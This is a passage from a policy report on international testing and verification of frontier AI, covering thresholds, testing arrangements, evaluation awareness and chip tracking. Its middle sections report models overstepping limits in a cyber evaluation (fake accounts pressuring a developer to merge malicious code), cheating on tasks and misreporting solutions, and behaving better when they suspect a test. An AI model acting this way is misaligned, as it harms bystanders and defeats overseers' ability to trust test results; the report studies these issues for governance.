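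Rules about use suit ordinary harms better than catastrophic ones. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and migration among the EU's high-risk areas. Most of these rules do not apply yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new dates as December 2027 for the listed areas and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Biological Weapons Convention also defines what it prohibits by purpose, under what lawyers call the general purpose criterion. But purpose is hard to infer from a model's activity. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search for software vulnerabilities, in which the model does the same thing whether the search is for a security firm's legitimate work or for an attack.

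Laws consider a developer's size mainly to spare small companies. New York first set thresholds for compute spending, at $5 million for a single frontier model and $100 million in total, and then switched to California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Revenue is a poor criterion for an international body because it has little to do with danger, and a government could fund a frontier laboratory that sells nothing.

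The most workable rule seems to be to use compute to determine who must notify the body and a capability test to determine what happens next. The EU system already comes close to this. The Strategic Foresight Group, whose report the GCSP commentary presents, proposes a similar global rule that combines a compute band of 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with demonstrated abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Governments would review the band as algorithms improve.

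### Unreleased, open and distilled models

Testing models only before release leaves a serious gap, because it misses models that a company keeps for itself. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Under Hassabis's plan, OpenAI would have had no reason to submit that model, because it was not about to release it.

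EU law covers some internal use of models. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. It is debatable whether this includes a model that only helps to build its successor. Illinois will require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The developers make these assessments themselves, and three months is a long interval when a country's lead may last only months.

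The Illinois definitions also show how easily a list of incidents can miss the important ones. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. As far as is known, OpenAI's agents injured nobody in July, so a similar break-in would qualify only as deception, if at all. A testing body that wants to learn from near misses needs a wider definition, which should cover a model from the time its developer first relies on it for research.

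A testing body can easily get access to open-weight models, but if it finds a danger after release, the copies cannot be recalled. The EU does not exempt open models with systemic risk from its AI rules, though it gave providers of models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. These duties fall on the original provider, and someone who modifies the model takes them on only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Retraining a model to remove its refusals takes far less, so nobody has a provider's duties for the altered version. For models already in circulation, a testing body can do little more than warn people and help governments prepare.

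The testing body could do more by testing models before publication, but this rule would most burden developers that publish their weights, as DeepSeek does, and their governments would notice the burden. Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that the United States and China still share an interest here, because a terrorist could use an open model against either country. Both therefore have a reason to want the test, even if they disagree about who should bear the burden of it.

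Distillation is the most direct way around a compute threshold. A distilled model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the American states' threshold, regardless of what it had learned from the model it was distilled from. New York's original law had a separate criterion for distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The current definition, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes, depends on compute alone. The European Commission could still designate a distilled model because of its abilities, but only after someone noticed them. A testing body could extend its rules to every model trained largely on a covered model's outputs. Honest developers would declare their distilled models, but a developer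 that had copied a rival's model against its terms of use would have a strong reason not to.

### A body for civilian AI only

Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that international rules should begin with civilian AI, which they defined as all AI except what is built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They gave three main reasons. First, private companies dominated frontier development (in 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion), so the serious risks would probably appear there first. Second, governments were already discussing civilian regulation, and aviation and shipping offered models for it. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, and Trager and colleagues did not want civilian rules to wait for it.

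They also expected civilian rules to help with military AI later. Armies depend on civilian technology and suppliers, and inspectors would gain experience with methods they might one day apply to defence ministries. National regulators would deal with the companies, which should make governments less afraid of losing secrets to an international inspectorate. The private sector still leads in 2026, so the first reason has held up well.

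The objection to exempting military models is that rivals fear them most. Trager and colleagues themselves expected competition between armies to be fiercer than competition between firms, and expected states that had fallen behind to have the strongest incentive to cut corners. Their definition of a civilian model also depends on who builds it and for what purpose, and a government can change both. A commercial model remains civilian if an army buys it, but a nearly identical one that the same company builds under a ministry's authority does not. A state that disliked the tests could therefore place its best laboratory under military command, and other members would have no right to ask about its work. The Illinois act has a similar gap, since it applies only to non-governmental developers and excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

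Supporters can reply that states have reached narrow agreements where broad ones failed. The 1963 nuclear test ban, for example, left out underground tests. The GCSP commentary makes the same argument with examples from civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where governments began with practical measures against specific risks and added to them later.

The strength of this reply depends on the body's purpose. If the body is meant to keep commercial models from helping terrorists, or to learn from accidents in company laboratories, exempting armies does limited damage, as does the absence of a rival state. But the exemption would undermine a limit on development, because governments that agreed to slow down civilian AI while military projects continued would each suspect the others of moving their research into those projects, and they could not check. A civilian-only body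 is therefore a sensible place to start with testing and incident reports, but it cannot support a credible pause.

### Testing only for the worst dangers

A body can also limit the dangers it tests for. The narrowest option would be to test only whether a model gives real help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks, and whether it could escape human control. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk is similar, but also includes serious crimes that a model commits without supervision.

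Governments with little else in common have drawn up similar lists of AI risks. The GCSP commentary finds four recurring concerns: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It cites a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, that requires tests for extreme risks before release. It also reports that in May Bessent spoke of a protocol between Washington and Beijing to keep the most advanced models from terrorists. That is some evidence against Lewis's view that China appears unwilling to discuss such risks seriously, though such a protocol does not commit either country to outside testing.

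The agreement is most detailed on biology. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out of a dialogue that the non-profit runs with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. The dialogue brings together retired generals, diplomats and technical experts from thirteen countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India. Endorsers of the text include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosafety centre at Tianjin University, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University and the United Service Institution of India.

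They recommend that governments start with outcomes that could do great harm worldwide and leave lesser biological risks aside for now. Safety evaluations before deployment should become routine and use thresholds based on capability. Governments should be able to attack-test models themselves, or oversee others who do, without making anything dangerous in a laboratory to prove that a risk is real. If necessary, they should develop safe substitute experiments. Testers should also examine models in combination with robots and other tools, because a model may be more dangerous with laboratory equipment than alone. Governments should consider when to restrict open weights, for instance for models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.

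The recommendations cover specialised biological models as well as general-purpose ones. The EU's rules for general-purpose models and the Illinois act apply only to general models, so they may exclude a program trained only on genomes or proteins, however dangerous its designs are. A body that tests for a few dangers may therefore need to examine more kinds of model than one that tests frontier models for every danger.

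The document is limited evidence of what governments would accept. The participants spoke for themselves, the text does not necessarily reflect all their views, and CNAS makes no institutional endorsements. Many of the recommendations are only for governments to "consider" or "explore" something, and most concern national measures. The document recommends nothing beyond dialogue on international agreements and institutions. The endorsers agree fairly well on what to test for, but they have not agreed that a foreigner should do the testing or that a bad result should stop a release.

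States agree less about the other dangers. Biological weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, as Lewis points out, so most states give up little by keeping AI away from them. But governments carry out cyberattacks themselves, and GCSP reports that hostile states have already used frontier models to automate them. A government may want a rival's commercial models tested for this ability while its own agencies develop it. Loss of control is the most debated danger and the hardest to define. Experts also disagree about whether mass manipulation belongs on the list, and testing for it would raise questions about propaganda and censorship on which the United States and China are unlikely to agree.

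Members may be unable to use the same test even for a danger they agree on. The GCSP commentary predicts that some evaluations will remain classified while scientists standardise others for open international use. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct, a tester has to know the right answer, and the states that know it will not share it. The body could probably run common tests for much of cyber risk and parts of biology, but for nuclear weapons it would have to rely on what the nuclear powers chose to report about their own companies' models.

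## Testing a rival's model without exposing its secrets

Even when states agree on which dangers to test for, both the developer and the tester have many secrets to protect. The developer's worst fear is that testers copy the weights. Testers may also learn how the company trained the model, and they will certainly learn its weaknesses, which they are there to find. A list of prompts that defeat a model's refusals helps attackers until the developer has fixed the problem. Testers who only send questions and read the answers still collect material for distillation (training another model on those answers). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worry about this enough to share information on copying attempts.

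The tester may be looking at the wrong model. A developer could present an older model than the one it uses, or a version it had retrained to answer badly on biology. The tester also has to keep its questions secret so that the developer cannot train for them. Some test material is hazardous, such as the answer key for a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. A state's cyberattack tests may also reveal which software flaws its own agencies know about.

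*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that outsiders can check. For example, outsiders could check a claim that the model with a specified digital fingerprint answered fewer than a fifth of a specified set of questions correctly, with specified tools and a specified amount of computing time, but not a claim that the model is safe. The paper discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and finds that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others. For testing, oversight can mean people examining a model or another party's test of it, proof can mean cryptographic evidence of what a computer ran, and infrastructure can mean the chips and buildings that both sides have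 to trust. Most practical arrangements combine these approaches.

| Arrangement | What the sides share | Who must trust whom | State of readiness | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a running model | Questions and answers | The tester trusts the developer to run the right model and forget the questions | In use | The tester cannot see what is answering |
| Testers on the developer's site | Records, staff time, perhaps the model's inner workings | The developer trusts the visitors, and the visitors trust the developer's machines | Possible now between friendly parties | Fear of spying |
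| National institutes, with foreign auditors of the method | Settings, logs, scores | The auditors trust the institute to report honestly | Partly in place | A government that protects its own company |
| Jointly guarded neutral facility | Weights and questions, inside one building | Both sides trust the guards and the equipment | A proposal | Theft, seizure, or escape of the model |
| Sealed test on a sealed model | A score and two fingerprints | Both sides trust the chip and the test program | Suitable chips exist | Attacks by states, and results nobody can look behind |

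### Remote access

In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on the developer's computers and testers send it questions through an application programming interface (API), the kind of connection that paying customers use. The testers don't need a copy of the weights or access to the developer's buildings. But the developer runs the machines that receive the questions, so the testers have only its promise not to keep them.

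Rival companies have already tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's publicly available models for made-up facts and misaligned behaviour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated misuse, but found o3 better aligned than its own models. This is mild evidence that a competitor can test honestly, at least when others can get the same models and repeat the work.

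The two companies then tried to make the practice binding. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September 2026, and *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, summarised the terms. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The companies reached the contract stage before dropping the deal for unknown reasons.

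Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests that besides the risk of distillation, testing would reveal things about a rival's model that trade secret law normally protects. It could also create liability, because if a company releases a model after a rival has documented a danger, there is written proof that the company knew. The first company to accept outside tests would take on that legal risk while its competitors avoided it, so Ehsan doubts that such testing can stay voluntary. Ehsan writes for investors and relies on a podcast for the facts, and nobody outside the companies knows whether any of these obstacles kept them from agreeing.

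Still, the case is discouraging for testing between states. The two companies work under the same laws and had tested each other before. They were discussing the least intrusive kind of access, to models any customer can use. If one had broken its promise about data, the other could have sued. An American company that made the same contract with a Chinese institute would have much less hope of enforcing it.

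Governments that trust each other allow testers more access. UK AISI has tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for a tendency to sabotage safety research. For a later cyber evaluation, it used Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers need this access to measure ability, because a model that refuses to write an attack scores poorly even if it could have written one. But a tester could also use an unguarded model for real attacks, so Anthropic could reasonably give this access to a British institute but hardly to a Chinese one.

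### Testers on the developer's site

Visitors to a laboratory can learn far more than remote testers. They can question engineers, read training records, and watch staff load the model's weights and compute the weight file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They can also use interpretability tools, which examine the numbers inside a model as it runs for signs of what drives its answers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes these tools as inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to another party. They can still reveal evidence that a model's answers do not contain, and remote testers usually cannot get the numbers the tools need through an API.

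The brief lists audits by people as one option and notes that they require some access and trust, which are difficult to grant between rivals. A company can search departing visitors for storage devices, but it can't remove what they have learned, and a training method may be simple enough to remember in one sentence. The visitors have to rely on machines that the host has set up. If they bring their own, the host has to worry about what is hidden in them. The brief calls the general problem a trade-off between transparency and security, and points out that even basic facts such as a data centre's location or capacity can reveal other strategic information.

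Site visits therefore seem best suited to a company and its own government, or to close allies. Rivals could use a weaker form, in which inspectors check that the right file went into the machine but never see the test or the weights.

### National testing with outside auditors

Under another arrangement, each state's institute tests its own developers' models and other members audit how it does so, so no foreigner has access to the models. Sheehan (2026) argues for something close to this in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calling it "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes progress on its own track. This arrangement is politically the easiest for an outside state to accept, because the state could follow the common method without joining anything.

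The auditors would want the test settings, the logs and the reasons for the pass mark, much of which is not very sensitive. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that American and Chinese companies already know the general technical measures, so governments give little away by discussing them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares areas of safety research by the risk that cooperation would spread dangerous abilities or secrets, and finds that verification mechanisms and shared protocols are among the more suitable for cooperation.

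Auditors could check an institute's competence by giving every institute the same open-weight model. If one scores it at 40 percent and another at 55, the difference comes from the method, and the auditors can look for the cause. The International Network's joint exercises have worked much like this. In one led by Singapore, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts on five kinds of harm, including privacy violations, violent crime and attempts to get round a model's refusals. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. Automatic grading by another AI model was not always reliable enough to replace human graders. That matters for any scheme that keeps people from reading the answers, because it would have to rely on automatic grading.

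The institutes ran these exercises on models that anyone could download, so they never had to protect a developer's secrets. The results can show that an institute knows how to test a model, but not that it reports honestly when a model from its own country's leading company fails.

An institute may also lack the power or staff to keep dangerous models off the market in its own country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed American framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up with about five frontier laboratories. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers the British institute's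 expertise and says that it is not seeking to mandate requirements. A foreign auditor who approved either institute's methods would learn something about the quality of its tests, but not whether a dangerous model had been kept off the market.

### A neutral facility

Rivals that do not trust each other's institutes could build a site that neither controls. The UN board's brief describes neutral data centres that the parties build and physically secure together. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that states could verify AI work in large data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they consider workable combines special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres with a mutually verified centre for computations that must stay private.

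For a test there, the two sides might buy more machines than they need, take apart a random sample, and install the rest. The developer would bring the weights on one encrypted drive, and the tester would bring the questions on another. Guards from both sides would watch the doors while the test ran on computers with no outside connection. Only the results that the sides had agreed beforehand to release would leave the building, and both sides would then watch the drives being destroyed. Testing needs much less compute than training, so the building could be fairly small.

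The developer would have to move its most valuable file from its own premises to a building where a rival's guards work. A corrupt technician could copy it, or the host country could seize it in a crisis. A developer might accept those risks for a model it was about to publish, since it would have little left to protect, but the test is least urgent then.

The facility would also have to contain the model, which even Britain's institute failed to do in its cyber evaluation of Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos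 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming most of its work around the start of October: it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. Britain and Anthropic could handle the incident as partners, and they published their investigations on the same day. If an American model had attacked people in China from a jointly run facility, the two governments would have had to settle who was responsible, and each might have suspected the other of arranging the attack.

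### A sealed test on a sealed model

Some recent AI chips support confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip hides its contents even from the computer's owner. The UN board's brief explains how two parties could use it for an evaluation. They agree on a program that both can read, and each supplies something that the other cannot, in this case the model and the test questions. Neither learns anything about the other's secret except the program's final output. In practice the steps would be roughly these:

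1. Both sides review the program that will ask the questions, grade the answers and print the score.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and the tester encrypts the questions.
3. The chip produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program it has loaded. Each side checks it and only then releases its decryption key to the protected area.
4. The program runs the test and prints a score, together with the fingerprints of the weights and the questions.
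5. The chip erases the rest.

Test scores carry too little information to leak a model's weights, but they could leak an encryption key. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up eight trillion bits, while ten scores between 0 and 100 carry about 67 bits. A common type of encryption key has only 128 bits, so a dishonest program could leak one in two reports of ten scores each, and somebody who already had the file it encrypts could then open it. Both sides therefore have to read the program closely and limit how often it runs.

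The method has support in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University institute, Dong calls for replicable third-party tests and argues that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues similarly from the Western side for checking narrow claims while keeping weights, data and test sets hidden, though neither text commits a government to anything.

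The chips are the weak point. According to the UN board, confidential computing is unlikely to be secure against everything a state can do, and states are the attackers that matter here. China would also have to trust a chip whose signing keys an American company had installed, and the United States would have the same problem with a Chinese chip. The board thinks several countries would have to audit the hardware and software together to be confident that neither contained a back door. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to reduce the need to trust the chips by recording what goes in and out of a cluster, but this produces only raw evidence of computation, which someone still has to interpret.

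The board reports that some experts think stronger hardware could be ready in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. Until it is ready, a sealed test inside a jointly guarded building looks more promising than either safeguard alone, because the guards make physical attacks on the chip harder and the chip protects the weights from the guards.

A less obvious drawback of a sealed test is that nobody can check how the model got its score. In the British cyber evaluation, the natural score was whether the model had retrieved the data. Its attack on a bystander showed up in the record of its actions, which a sealed test would have erased. Even when such records are available, reading them takes care. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running a cheating benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and at first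 believing that the automatic graders had flagged it wrongly. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code.

Members could keep the full record, encrypted under two keys, so that a joint panel could open it after an alarming score. This would help with disputes, but the developer would know that its secrets might come out. Biology problems with fixed answers also fit more easily into a protected area than a week-long task in which hundreds of agents work together. Testers who cannot see the model's answers cannot use them to improve their prompts, so they may underestimate what the model can do.

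### What a test result can prove

Test results that show a model is dangerous are usually stronger evidence than results that suggest it is safe. If a model solves a difficult attack problem that was not in its training data, it has the ability. A low score proves less, because the testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, or the developer may have weakened the version they tested. Similarly, one successful attack proves that a model's safeguards have a hole, but failed attacks show only that those testers did not find one. This is a problem for a testing body that is supposed to reassure rivals, because reassurance depends on the weaker kind of evidence.

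Chance explains part of the weakness. If a model misbehaves in a share *r* of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At the rate in the British evaluation, nine in 43, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even with 43 clean runs, a tester could only have concluded with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below about 7 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. At one in 1,000, a model that handles a million tasks a day would still misbehave a thousand times daily.

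More runs help only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, which has become doubtful. Evaluation awareness is when a model recognises a test and behaves differently as a result. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release frontier model had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

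A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave any differently, so testers need to check whether the suspicion affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one attempt to do this. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools to read internal signals, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge model marked 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 as showing this effect, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the effect made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

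peralice measured the effect more directly, in a tentative experiment that took a couple of days. Fable 5.2 had an easy opportunity to cheat on a task and took it in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added one line to the prompt, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. By the formula above, a tester would need eight runs to have a 95 percent chance of catching Fable 5.2 cheating without the line, and 42 runs with it. Worse, a tester who ran thousands of tests with the line would get a very precise figure of 7 percent for a model whose rate without it was five times as high.

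A developer and a tester can look at the same results and disagree about why a model behaved well. When Anthropic and the British institute investigated the July incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of the evaluation. Rivals who saw only a sealed score, without the data these partners share, would have no way to settle the question.

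A model's belief that it is in a test does not excuse bad behaviour, though. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the British evaluation in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Testers can also try to make their tests more realistic, and UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which people use models. A rival's testers would find this harder because they know much less than the developer about how its model is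 normally used.

Nuclear warheads are easier to inspect than AI models. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its front section with covers over the warheads. The inspectors could count the covered objects without seeing their design, much as a sealed test would give inspectors a score without showing them the model. But they could count every warhead on the missile, and inspection did not change the warheads. An AI model may behave differently when tested, and a test samples only a tiny part of what it might do. The treaty also limited the number of warheads, so inspectors could check compliance by counting them. A test score is only indirect evidence of whether a model will cause harm, which is what governments care about, and it can go out of date within weeks if the developer trains the model further or connects it to new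 tools.

A warhead count is also incomplete proof, because it covers one missile on one day and excludes anything hidden elsewhere. But the comparison suggests that arms-control methods suit chips better than test scores. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. This conclusion applies to development that relies on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. The preparation includes a secure, affordable way to check hardware without exposing private information, and sealed testing needs something similar.

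Tests before release remain necessary, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that they can no longer be the main means of control. It recommends relying more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and renewing permission regularly. This is sensible advice for a country's own regulator, but applying it between rivals would require more access than any of the arrangements above. A government that might allow one sealed test before a release would have to let foreigners monitor the model for as long as it was in use.

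## Detecting undeclared training and substituted models

Even a well-arranged test gives information only about the model the testers are given. To find out whether an undeclared model exists, a verifier needs an account of all the computing power that could have trained it. The verifier also needs records from the machines that run the developer's model, to catch a developer that swaps in another version after the test.

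According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the IAEA's early safeguards focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though in each case the weapons programme was discovered or given up before it produced a weapon.

For AI, most proposals start by counting chips, because only a few companies can make them. Data and algorithms take up little space, and electricity has many other uses, so they are harder to track.

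### How much hardware a training run needs

The size of a training project follows from a simple division:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training)

Suppose a developer wants to finish a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days, using chips that each deliver 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second in practice. That is about 40 percent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, an older chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip would perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations and the run would need about 320,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including the equipment around them, the chips would draw roughly 450 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts with overheads, or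 a similar 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days | 320,000 | 450 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 180 days | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in two years | 40,000 | 55 MW |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days, on chips 2.3 times as fast | 140,000 | 200 to 450 MW |
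| The same ability after one year of better algorithms | 107,000 | 150 MW |
| The same ability after three years of better algorithms | 12,000 | 17 MW |

The faster chip corresponds to Nvidia's later GB200, based on the speeds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* by Rahman (2026). Each newer chip also draws more power, so total electricity use falls proportionally less than the number of chips.

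Rahman calculates that under current conditions a training run longer than about four and a half months is not worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money will finish first. If a treaty slowed progress everywhere, that limit could rise to about two years. A successful cap would therefore make small, slow runs more attractive, although every extra month would also give inspectors and informants more time to notice them.

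Better algorithms matter most over several years. Rahman uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate continued, a project that needs 450 megawatts today would need less than 10 megawatts in about three and a half years, and one that needs 45 would fall to 10 in about sixteen months.

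### Chip sales and registers

A chip register would give every AI chip an identity and record its owner and location from the factory to the scrapyard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such registers as feasible in the near term. They are practical because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. They think nobody could hide a factory for frontier chips today.

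Chips already in circulation are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, while the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Further research could probably reduce the number of chips without a known owner to around a million. If a single government held all of those, and they were as fast as the chips in the example, it could carry out three runs of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at once. The chips are probably scattered among many ordinary buyers, but a rival would want better evidence of this.

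American export controls have become the main testing ground for tracking chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate visits to data centres as highly effective, but expensive and open to deception. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that inspectors had been shown dummy servers carrying the right labels. Inspectors therefore need to check that the machines work, and preferably verify the chips' identities cryptographically.

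A cheaper method is to pick chips at random from a register and order their owners to deliver them to a nearby embassy within a day or two. If an owner had diverted a tenth of its chips, 29 such orders would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one diverted chip. If it had diverted one in a hundred, the same chance would require about 300 orders.

Servers at known locations can also check roughly where a chip is. A server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, and a capable adversary may be able to defeat it, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining it with registers and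 inspections.

Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, passed a House of Representatives committee unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate may add it to the annual defence bill. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, so Nvidia's work on its own product is better evidence than Foster's account.

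The bill is meant to keep chips away from China. The same technology could help verify an agreement with China, but Beijing is unlikely to trust a system that American companies designed for the opposite purpose and run on their own servers.

### Finding data centres

Satellites can find a large data centre without anyone's permission, mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s, or newer chips of equal power, uses about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment like a hotel's or a hospital's, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. In the test they rely on, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small and comes from a single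 open study, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

The 450-megawatt project in the example is far above this limit, and even the 45-megawatt one should be visible if nobody is trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a state hiding a site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs 32,000 chips, which is within that range, but a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days needs more than three times the upper figure.

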